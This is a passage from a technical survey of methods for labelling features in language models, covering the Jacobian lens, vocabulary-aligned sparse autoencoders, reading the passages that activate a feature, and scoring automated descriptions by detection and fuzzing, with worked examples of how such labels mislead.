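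$$J_{\ell} = \underset{t \le t'}{\mathrm{average}}\;\frac{\partial h^{\mathrm{last}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}$$

The lens then scores the vocabulary as the logit lens does, after multiplying the vector by this matrix:

$$y^{\ell} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}\, h^{\ell})$$

Setting $J_{\ell}$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Because the average covers later positions, the top words are those that a vector tends to make more likely at some point, not necessarily as the next token.

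In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence that contained the word "crookedly". At the token "ook" in that word, the readout began with "arithmetic" and "math", then changed to "nine" and "seven", and ended in the last layers with "edly", the next token. Since "ook" has nothing to do with arithmetic, a label taken from the vocabulary can describe the context as well as the token itself.

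The J-lens produces mostly uninterpretable readouts in roughly the first third of the network. It can name only concepts that are single tokens, a limit that natural language autoencoders avoid by producing sentences. When Gurnee and colleagues tried to rebuild activation vectors from small sets of J-lens word directions, usually no more than 25, these never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

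A word-level label can leave out grammatical information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top words of the readout. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model's answer fit the category both times, but the category's name appeared in the readout only when the question was about part of speech.

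Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for each concept into a part built from 16 J-lens directions, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and name it, and swapped one concept for another. Swapping the J-lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. This suggests that a J-lens label is informative about what the model can report, though the label leaves out most of the vector's variance.

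### Why the J-lens fails in early layers

The J-lens replaces all the remaining layers with one matrix. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when that is a good approximation. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer vector that follows from $h$. The linear map that predicts $f(h)$ with the smallest squared error is

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

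The J-lens uses the average slope of $f$ instead. Integration by parts connects the two. If $p(h)$ is the density of the vectors and $s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\, s(h)^{\top}\big]$$

For a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$, $s(h)$ equals $-\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}(h - \mu)$ and the right-hand side is exactly $W^*$, so the average slope is the best linear map. The further the distribution is from Gaussian, the larger the gap between the two can be.

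Even the best linear map misses curvature. Suppose a word's score rises with the square of some coordinate, and the coordinate is equally often positive and negative. The average slope is zero, so the lens misses an effect that may be large. Yan and colleagues found that both kinds of error in Qwen3-8B shrink in layers closer to the output, which is consistent with the noisy readouts in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself, so a lens meant to cover all later text is weighted towards the next token. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects improved the lens's readouts.

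The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may not hold for every model. An independent test on GPT-2 compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It also did worse at predicting the tokens that followed. However, the test fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences and then on 150, while Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the J-lens isn't meant for recovering the next token. Even with these limits, the results are a reason to check whether J-lens labels are better on a small model before relying on them.

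*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) runs the chosen vector through the model's remaining layers instead of using a linear approximation. It blocks attention to all other positions, so the output depends on that vector alone. On five tasks that involve naming what an image shows, the right word was among the top ten 54.7% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over layers, compared with 25.1% for the best earlier method. Some vectors that look uninterpretable through a linear lens therefore do hold a nameable concept. But iLens reads whole vectors, so its success doesn't show which feature carries the concept.

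### The same word for different senses

Even a readout with the right top word may be ambiguous. "Bug" has one row in $W_U$, which scores it in a passage about insects and in one about software. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, break such scores into smaller parts. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of $W_U$ themselves, so that each word's row $u_v$ becomes a mean row $\mu$, a weighted sum of shared directions $g_i$ and a remainder $r_v$. For a vector $h$ that a lens has prepared for scoring, the word's score splits the same way:

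$$h^{\top} u_v = h^{\top}\mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, h^{\top} g_i + h^{\top} r_v$$

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The shared directions accounted for 20.43 of the difference and the remainder for −0.06. The largest contributions came from directions associated with software defects. The shared directions do not always match the difference this closely. Across six models, they gave the correct sign and came within half of the true difference in 72% to 81% of comparisons.

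He and colleagues then tried to predict the sense of 20 ambiguous words from these contributions. They used training passages to choose eight directions for each sense, then assigned each new passage to the sense whose directions contributed most. For Qwen3.5-2B, the average accuracy across senses was 89.9%, compared with 40.8% when they shuffled the training labels. A classifier given the whole vector reached 95.8%. One can therefore usually tell the sense from the vector that produces "bug", but a researcher who writes down only the word loses that information.

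The choice of word can also depend on the text used to fit the lens. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses to the same model on text in different languages and applied them to identical vectors. In Ministral-3-8B, at one layer, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top words for every prompt. Lenses fitted on different samples of the same language gave different top words for at most 10% of prompts at that layer. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and German lenses gave different top words for up to 87% of prompts, yet at one layer the same shared direction contributed most to both top words in 81% of cases. These results come from selected layers, but they show that a single-word label can change completely while the content it describes stays much the same.

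### Adding the input side

The lenses described so far list only what a vector promotes. Query Lens, the method of Lee and colleagues, also lists what activates a feature. For the output side, it uses the full product of $(I + J_k)$ terms computed on a particular input, whereas the J-lens uses an average. For the first-layer feature that gave "anwhile" and "theless" under the logit lens, Query Lens gave "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", which suggests travel documentaries.

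For the input side, the method traces the encoder direction $e_i$ back through the earlier layers to the embeddings:

$$s_i^{\top} = e_i^{\top} \Big[\prod_{k \le \ell} (I + J_k)\Big] \hat{E}$$

Each column of $\hat{E}$ is the normalised difference between the embeddings of a candidate token and the current token. A high score means swapping the current token for the candidate should raise the feature's activation. The score accounts for processing between the embedding and the feature, which the simpler list $W_E e_i$ leaves out.

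The candidates still replace only the current token. The agreement feature in Pythia-70m fires on the last word before the verb when the subject, several tokens earlier, is plural. If that last word is "cabinet", swapping it for another noun would not change the subject's number, so a list of substitutes for "cabinet" could not explain the feature.

### A nearest word always exists

The lenses rank words by how strongly a feature affects their scores. A more direct approach is to measure the angle between the feature's direction and each word's embedding, and name the feature after the closest word. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

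This procedure can't fail to return a name. Imagine a model with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three words, with "cabinet" at (1, 0), "cupboard" at (0.96, 0.28) and "drawer" at (0.8, 0.6). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their coordinates:

| Feature direction | "cabinet" | "cupboard" | "drawer" | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 | drawer |
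| (−0.28, 0.96) | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.35 | drawer |
| (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.80 | drawer |

All three features are named "drawer". The name fits the first feature well and the second weakly, while the third points in almost the opposite direction from the word. A nearest-word label is therefore uninformative without the cosine similarity between the feature and the word.

*VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this cosine for SAEs trained on GPT-2-small. For ordinary SAEs, the nearest embedding typically had a cosine of only 0.1 to 0.2. A rough calculation suggests that chance would give about the same. If 50,257 word vectors pointed in random directions in GPT-2-small's 768 dimensions, the nearest one to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.15. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but a name with so low a cosine deserves little trust.

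### Training features to lie near words

Zhang and colleagues then trained dictionaries whose features would lie near words. For each decoder direction $d_i$, their vocabulary-aligned sparse autoencoder (VASAE) finds the highest cosine with any token embedding $w_v$:

$$s_i = \max_{v} \cos(d_i, w_v)$$

It adds a term to the usual training loss that rewards high values of $s_i$, averaged over the $n$ features:

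$$L = L_{\text{recon}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Training updates the features but not the embeddings, so a feature's nearest word can change. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.0001 for GPT-2-small. Each dictionary had as many features as the model has vocabulary items, with at most 32 active at once. Zhang and colleagues compared VASAE with an ordinary SAE and with a version whose decoder directions were the token embeddings. The table gives averages over layers. "Prediction recovery" is 1 if the model predicts text as well from the reconstructed vectors as from the originals, and 0 if it predicts as badly as it does from vectors of zeros.

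| Model | Dictionary | Variance explained | Prediction recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Ordinary SAE | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2-small | VASAE | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2-small | Fixed to embeddings | −0.434 | −0.606 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary SAE | 0.931 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VASAE | 0.931 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed to embeddings | −0.021 | 0.032 |

In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2-small, 89% to 94% of VASAE features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their nearest word, compared with 68.5% in layer 11. No feature of the ordinary SAEs reached 0.8. The names of the well-aligned features covered only 53% to 56% of the vocabulary, so many of these features shared a name.

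Zhang and colleagues had to raise $\lambda$ fiftyfold to get strong alignment in Llama-3.1-8B, and they report that this changed reconstruction only slightly. In layer 0, 92.8% of features then passed the 0.8 threshold. Alignment was lower in layer 15 and unstable in the last layer, layer 31. They suggest that word names suit the early layers better because the vectors there are still close to the embeddings.

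The collapse of the fixed version is evidence against reading the GPT-2 result to mean that about nine in ten features in the middle layers can be words without loss. If a sparse sum of word vectors were enough to rebuild the residual stream, fixing the directions to the embeddings should have done far less damage. Part of the gap may have another explanation, since the fixed decoder, as Zhang and colleagues write it, lacks the constant offset that the other two have. In layers 0 to 10, VASAE still has about 3,000 to 5,500 features that are not close to any word, and these may account for much of the reconstruction.

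The percentage also counts every feature in the dictionary, however rarely it fires. A feature that never fires has no effect on reconstruction, so only the added term would act on it, pulling it towards a word. A better test of the names would weight each feature by how much it contributes on real text.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the names in context by displaying, at each position in a sentence, the well-aligned feature whose activation was furthest above its average for that sentence. For "The cafe is located on Baker Street, just around the corner", the names in the early and middle layers of GPT-2-small included "located", "Street" and "corner". The display excluded features far from any word, so it doesn't show how much activity they accounted for.

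### From the nearest word to the feature's meaning

Zhang and colleagues write that a VASAE name is "not a feature explanation". Even with a perfect cosine, the name describes only the decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active. The encoder determines when the feature is active, since its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^{\top} h + b_i)$.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose a feature's decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6), exactly the vector for "drawer", its encoder direction is (−0.6, 0.8), and its bias is zero. The feature is named "drawer", but its activation on the vector for that word is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. It fires most strongly on vectors that point along its encoder direction, which is at a right angle to the vector for "drawer".

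A feature's encoder and decoder directions are related but not identical. In Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng found an average cosine of about 0.8 between them, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was much lower in all layers. The extra term in VASAE's loss acts only on the decoder, so it does not make a feature called "drawer" fire on text about drawers. Because of this gap, Liu and colleagues separately score interpretations of each feature's inputs, its effects, and how the two are connected.

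What a feature does after it fires depends on the later layers, and some of its effects involve no particular word. Liu and Deng examined how features affect attention in the next layer. They multiplied each decoder direction by a head's query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to get a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$ for the feature. The score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

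measures how strongly feature $i$ at one position would draw that head's attention to a position where feature $j$ is active ($d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the head's vectors). They then simulated a competition for attention among all the features in the dictionary. A feature counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gave more than 95% of its attention to just ten features.

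On average, 53.8% of features met this standard in Gemma-2-9B, 39.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because the simulation lets thousands of features compete at once, and real text activates far fewer. Removing features gives firmer evidence. When Liu and Deng removed a query specialist on a passage that activated it, the relevant head's attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed a comparison feature of similar size.

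A feature of this kind might direct a head's attention to the subject of the sentence, and its nearest word would not indicate this. Liu and Deng did not establish what each specialist directs attention to, but they found that features in the Gemma models were best placed to influence attention in the middle layers, where coherent word lists were rarest. In most layers of those models, features without a coherent list also had higher attention scores than features with one. In the early layers of Llama the relation was reversed, and features that responded to particular input tokens could have the higher attention scores. A word label for such a feature can describe its input correctly but omit its effect on attention.

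A feature's closeness to a word may also not determine how later layers respond to it. Lee and colleagues found that the same feature has markedly different effects on different parts of the network, and they propose that each part responds to only a few dimensions of the vector. If a head in the two-dimensional model responded only to the second coordinate, it would respond identically to a feature at (−0.8, 0.6) and to "drawer" at (0.8, 0.6), although the cosine between them is −0.28. It would respond differently to "drawer" and "cupboard", although their cosine is 0.94. The nearest word is therefore a starting guess, and checking it requires text in which the feature fires.

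## Reading the passages that activate a feature

The most common way to label a feature is to run a large collection of text through the model, read the passages where the feature is most active, and write down what they share. The display usually highlights the active tokens and includes some words on either side, so the label can mention context. Unlike a probe, this method can reveal patterns that no linguist has annotated. But the label depends on which passages the researcher sees and what they notice in them.

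### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, read dictionary features this way two years before Bricken and colleagues published their sparse autoencoders. They trained a single dictionary on vectors from all 12 layers of BERT. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a direction that appears in one layer should still be present in later ones. Instead of using an encoder, they found the code for each vector $x$ by optimisation:

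$$\alpha(x) = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \|x - \Phi\alpha\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the feature directions, $\alpha_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

For each feature, Yun and colleagues averaged the 1,000 highest activations in each layer. When this average peaked in the early layers, the feature usually responded to one meaning of a word (low-level). When it peaked after layer 6, the feature responded either to a phrase or sentence pattern (mid-level) or to something that spanned a longer stretch of text (high-level). The averages couldn't separate mid-level from high-level features, so Yun and colleagues sorted those by reading the passages that activated them.

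One low-level feature follows the word "left". At layer 0, its top passages mixed "he left his family" with "left hand" and "left halfback". By layer 4, all of them used "left" as a verb. Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. A classifier that saw only this feature's activation at layer 4 identified the verb uses of "left" with an F1 score of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned for tagging scored 96.3%, and an older tagger 94.1%. The comparison flatters the feature, since the taggers must handle every word and the classifier only one. Even so, a single direction in an early layer carries a distinction that the label "left" omits. (Later benchmarks test many ambiguous words at once.)

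The written label went beyond what was tested. Yun and colleagues defined this sense of "left" as "leaving, exiting", but the top passages at layer 4 include a man who "left everything to his son" and a government that "had left thousands unemployed". In both, "left" is a verb but doesn't mean exiting. The mismatch is clearer for a feature they labelled "light", defined as the natural agent that makes things visible. Its top passages mention a light-brown Volkswagen, "light horsemen" and pirates "in a sympathetic light". The word "light" alone describes that feature better than the word with its definition.

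### Patterns in a sentence

A mid-level feature that Yun and colleagues called "unit exchange" fires on measurements with a conversion in parentheses, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". They found that none of its top 200 passages fit this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. The top passages at layer 4 included football records with numbers in parentheses, and those at layer 6 included film roles followed by actors' names. The label therefore fits only the later layers, although the direction is the same at all of them. Other patterns emerged sooner. For a feature described as "something unfortunate happened", 94% of the top passages already fit at layer 4.

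Yun and colleagues also tested a label by editing a sentence. One feature seemed to detect several adjectives in a row, and one of its top passages described an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They changed the passage and measured the feature's activation at layer 8:

| Change to the passage | Activation |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
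| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| Three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| An unrelated sentence with a quotation mark | 0.0 |

The drop from 9.5 to 5.3 shows that the adjectives matter. But the passage with a full list of neutral adjectives scored lower than the one with a shorter list of expressive ones, which the label "consecutive adjectives" does not explain. The feature may also track the language of reviews, since many of its top passages come from reviews. Yun and colleagues wrote a new sentence as a further check, and it scored 7.9, but it was about a well-received book. The unrelated sentence changed both the topic and the adjectives, so either change could explain its score of zero. A list of adjectives in a text that isn't a review would be a better test.

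### Finding the other tokens that matter

For high-level features, the highlighted token may reveal little, because the pattern lies in the surrounding text. Yun and colleagues used LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output on one input. They made many copies of a passage, replaced tokens at random positions with a marker for unknown words, and recorded the feature's activation each time. They then fitted a linear approximation:

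$$f(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_t w_t z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is intact and 0 if the marker has replaced it. A large positive weight $w_t$ means that hiding token $t$ lowers the activation. The fit counts copies more heavily the closer they are to the original.

One feature fired on the openings of biographies, and LIME gave high weights to the birth date, the name, the family relation and the career. Another fired on repeated text. In one of its top passages, "can't get you out of my head" occurred twice, and in another, "class passenger, star alliance" occurred three times. Yun and colleagues concluded that this feature responds to repetition regardless of which words are repeated. No word-level label could therefore describe it, and later studies look for this kind of feature directly.

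LIME's weights show which tokens affect a feature's activation, but not how those tokens combine. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 when two copies of a phrase are intact and 0 when either is missing. If random masking hides each copy half the time, the average activation is 5 with the first copy present and 0 without it, so an unweighted linear fit gives each copy a weight of 5. A feature that added 5 for each phrase, regardless of whether the two matched, would get the same weights. To distinguish the two features, a researcher could replace one copy with different words, then replace both copies with the same new words. Only the repetition feature's activation should return to 10 in the second case.

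### The same token in different contexts

Even in a transformer with only one layer, Bricken and colleagues found many features that depend on both a token and its surroundings, which they call token-in-context features. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the", in different contexts. One feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes words such as "denominator". It also fires on "special" and "this", which can precede the same kinds of noun. In a larger dictionary, one feature for "the" in machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while another, for abstract algebra, promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". As with the apostrophe features, a label that names only the token doesn't distinguish between them.

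A word label can become less accurate as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found features in small dictionaries that seemed to fire on every occurrence of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Larger dictionaries had many "P" features, each for a different context. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the single-token feature was a blurred version of these, because the model doesn't need to use MLP capacity for a prediction that depends on one token alone.

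Sometimes the shared property isn't visible in the passages. Three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary fired on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. One fired more on letters and another more on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They decoded its other top passages and found ordinary text, which they did not find in the top passages of the other two features.

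### Strong and weak activations

A label can fail because the feature fires where the label doesn't apply (a lack of specificity) or stays inactive where it does (a lack of sensitivity). The passages that activate a feature most strongly give a biased view of specificity and no information about sensitivity.

Because Arabic characters are easy to identify, Bricken and colleagues could measure both how often a feature for Arabic script fires on other text and how often it misses Arabic. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% among tokens that barely activate the feature and 98% among those with activations above 5. Anyone who read only the top passages would see almost nothing but Arabic and overestimate the feature's specificity. In a random sample, the feature also failed to fire on five occurrences of the Arabic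 prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fired instead.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for concepts that aren't defined by any set of characters, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure. To check specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 to 3. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), a label scores 3 if it cleanly identifies the highlighted text, but only 2 if it relates to the nearby context. This scale may favour token-level labels.

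All four features matched their labels well when they activated strongly, but less well when they activated weakly. The bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges and monuments, and the transit feature fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show how specific a typical feature is. They also report trouble measuring sensitivity.

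The top passages can also make a concept look narrower than it is. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on passages about nuclear weapons. The feature also activates, less strongly, on passages about international conflict more broadly, including one about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq.

Sampling across activation levels corrects this bias. Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of them then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Even for features, examples from the higher intervals fitted the proposed label better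 than those from the lower ones. Bricken and colleagues argue, as do Templeton and colleagues, that strong activations matter most because they affect the output most. That is a good reason to interpret them first, but a label that fits only strong activations will mislead anyone who uses it to predict where the feature fires.

### One direction, several apparent concepts

Even a balanced sample of activations comes from a particular collection of text, and the choice of collection can change what a neuron appears to encode. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neurons in BERT's last layer and found the ten sentences in each of four collections that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical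 events and began with dates. Those from a collection of novels described people handling objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

Annotators found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which there was no reason to expect to be meaningful. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. A clear pattern among a direction's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction encodes that pattern.

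Bolukbasi and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why a direction in BERT's vector space can seem to encode different things in different collections of text. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in that space, so those furthest along a direction often resemble one another. Each collection occupies its own region, so the resemblance differs between collections. Annotator error adds to the problem, since some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

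Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection of sentences. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, which is still far more than expected by chance.

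These experiments used neurons and random directions, not dictionary features, and the vectors came from a special marker at the start of each input that stands for the whole sentence. A neuron has some value on every sentence, while a dictionary feature is inactive on most text, so the illusion could be weaker for dictionary features. The underlying problem can still affect their labels. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features whose labels describe a meaning. These features failed to fire on that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English. They also missed it more often when Serbian was written in Cyrillic than when the same words were written in Latin letters. The gap grew in deeper layers.

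Other features do generalise. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was, on average, the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. The obvious way to check a label is to read passages from several kinds of text, and in several languages if the label describes a meaning. This can show that the label is too narrow, but a pattern that holds in four collections might still fail in a fifth.

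### The highlighted word

Readers tend to notice the highlighted word first, but the cause of the activation may be elsewhere in the passage. For the agreement feature in Pythia-70m, the top passages would highlight nouns such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". A reader might reasonably label the feature "nouns", because the plural subject, "keys", is not highlighted. Masking tokens, as LIME does, would help find the cause, since hiding "keys" should lower the activation at "cabinet".

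Ronge and colleagues found several such errors in labels that a language model had written for Llama 3.1 8B features from activating text. One feature was labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it did not fire on "coffee" alone. It fired on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Another feature, labelled as being about coffee and its origins, fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". In the opposite error, a feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on "coffin" because it responded to the token "coff". Ronge and colleagues note that the labels didn't indicate how much each feature depended on context. They studied selected examples, so the results don't show how common these errors are.

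Expert readers may also write labels that are correct but too short. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined the labels an expert wrote for 722 features in the *Sparse Feature Circuits* project. The expert used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Some of these features may do nearly the same thing at different layers, and the project concentrated on a few kinds of concept, so the overlap is probably higher than in a random sample. Still, a reader couldn't tell from the label "plural nouns" which features fire on any plural and which need a particular context.

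### Changing the text

Editing the input can help distinguish between explanations that fit the top passages equally well. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired when a Python program misspelled a variable as "rihgt". It did not fire on typing errors in English prose, but it did fire on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code rather than typing errors in general. Another feature fired on the function name "bar" when the program defined "bar" to add numbers, but not to multiply them. It also fired when "bar" called another function that added numbers. The label "bar" couldn't explain the difference, since the name was the same each time.

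Edits can also show that a label is too abstract. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on text with step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, taking the top 100 for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, sometimes with the words that usually precede them, into text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the combination with the lowest percentage, the effect was large for 23 of the 100 features.

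Ma and colleagues used another language model to test 248 of the remaining features with counterexamples. For each feature, the model guessed what pattern activated it, wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and reworded the feature's top passages while keeping their reasoning. It found exceptions to the label "reasoning" for all 248. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". Many labels for abstract concepts might fail this test, because the model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. But a reader who saw only the top passages would have had no reason to prefer the label "phrases that introduce an explanation" to "reasoning".

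Newly written text can test sensitivity as well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature and asked for ten new ones like them. They used no written label, so a bad label could not affect the result. Among 1,347 features of Gemma-2-2B with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples. Whether these features fire therefore depends on something the judges did not notice.

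The true share of insensitive features may be higher. Tian and colleagues cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the active one. They then excluded the many features that no longer fired on their own examples, along with rare features, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. Features that depend on more distant words were therefore especially likely to be excluded, and a reader who sees only a short excerpt would be unlikely to label them correctly.

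## Scoring written descriptions on tokens and on passages

Reading passages by hand is too slow for a dictionary with millions of features, so researchers have one language model write the descriptions and another test them. If a feature encodes context but the test passages never vary that context, a description that leaves it out can get a perfect score.

### From excerpts to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of this process, which they released as a library called Delphi. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature fires. For each feature, an explainer model reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description. A scorer model then uses the description to predict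 the feature's activity in other excerpts.

If a verb comes 40 tokens after its subject, no excerpt contains both. Paulo and colleagues expect their process to do poorly on features that depend on such long contexts, and they leave those features to future work.

The oldest of the scores is simulation, from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills and colleagues, 2023). It is the correlation score that Cunningham and colleagues used. With $\hat{a}_t$ for the predicted activation at token $t$ and $a_t$ for the true one, the score is:

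$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Simulation judges tokens, and it is expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for each one.

Paulo and colleagues ask the scorer yes-or-no questions instead of asking it for numbers. In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and picks out those in which the feature fires. This tests the description on passages, since the scorer never has to locate the active token. In fuzzing, the scorer reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the right ones are marked, which tests the description on tokens. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 excerpts per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs about $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, and $3,600 by the cheaper of two forms of simulation.

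Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions against 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Raters were meant to give the highest rating to descriptions that explain the activation of the tokens, which may have favoured the token-level scores.

### One feature under both tests

An example with invented counts shows what each test can miss. Suppose a feature fires on the last noun between a plural subject and its verb, but only in text about the home. It fires on "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Among 100 activating passages, the active token is "cabinet" in 40 and some other noun, such as "drawer" or "kitchen", in the other 60.

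The tests compare three descriptions: "the word 'cabinet'", "things around the home", and "a noun between a plural subject and its verb". In each test, the scorer judges 100 correct and 100 incorrect cases, and the score is the percentage of the 200 it judges correctly. The numbers in brackets are how many correct and incorrect cases it accepts.

| Test, with its incorrect cases | "Cabinet" | "Things around the home" | "A noun between a plural subject and its verb" |
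|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, random passages | 70% (40, 0) | 95% (95, 5) | 80% (80, 20) |
| Detection, same passages with a singular subject | 50% (40, 40) | 50% (95, 95) | 85% (80, 10) |
| Fuzzing, marks on random tokens | 70% (40, 0) | 85% (90, 20) | 85% (80, 10) |
| Fuzzing, marks on other household nouns | 70% (40, 0) | 50% (90, 90) | 80% (80, 20) |

The first test uses random passages as negatives, which are easy to reject because few of them are about the home. The topical description therefore scores highest, even though it doesn't mention grammar. The grammatical description loses points because random text also contains nouns between plural subjects and verbs, and because the scorer sometimes misreads the grammar. The second test uses hard negatives such as "The key to the cabinet is on the table", which keep the same topic and nouns but don't activate the feature. On this test,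 the grammatical description scores highest and the topical one does no better than guessing.

Moving the marks to other household nouns also reveals the flaw in the topical description, but it doesn't change the score of the label "cabinet". The feature fires in every fuzzing passage in the example, so all the passages have plural subjects. A test of this kind can't show that a description leaves out the subject. If "cabinet" had been the active token in all 100 passages, the one-word label would have scored 100% on both fuzzing tests and on detection with random passages, but 50% on detection with singular subjects.

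The choice of hard negatives determines which omission the test exposes. If the negatives had kept the grammar and changed the topic, as in "The ministers in the coalition are divided", the topical description would easily have scored higher. A fair test of this feature needs both kinds of negatives, and the researcher must run the model on them to confirm that the feature is inactive.

### Hard negatives in practice

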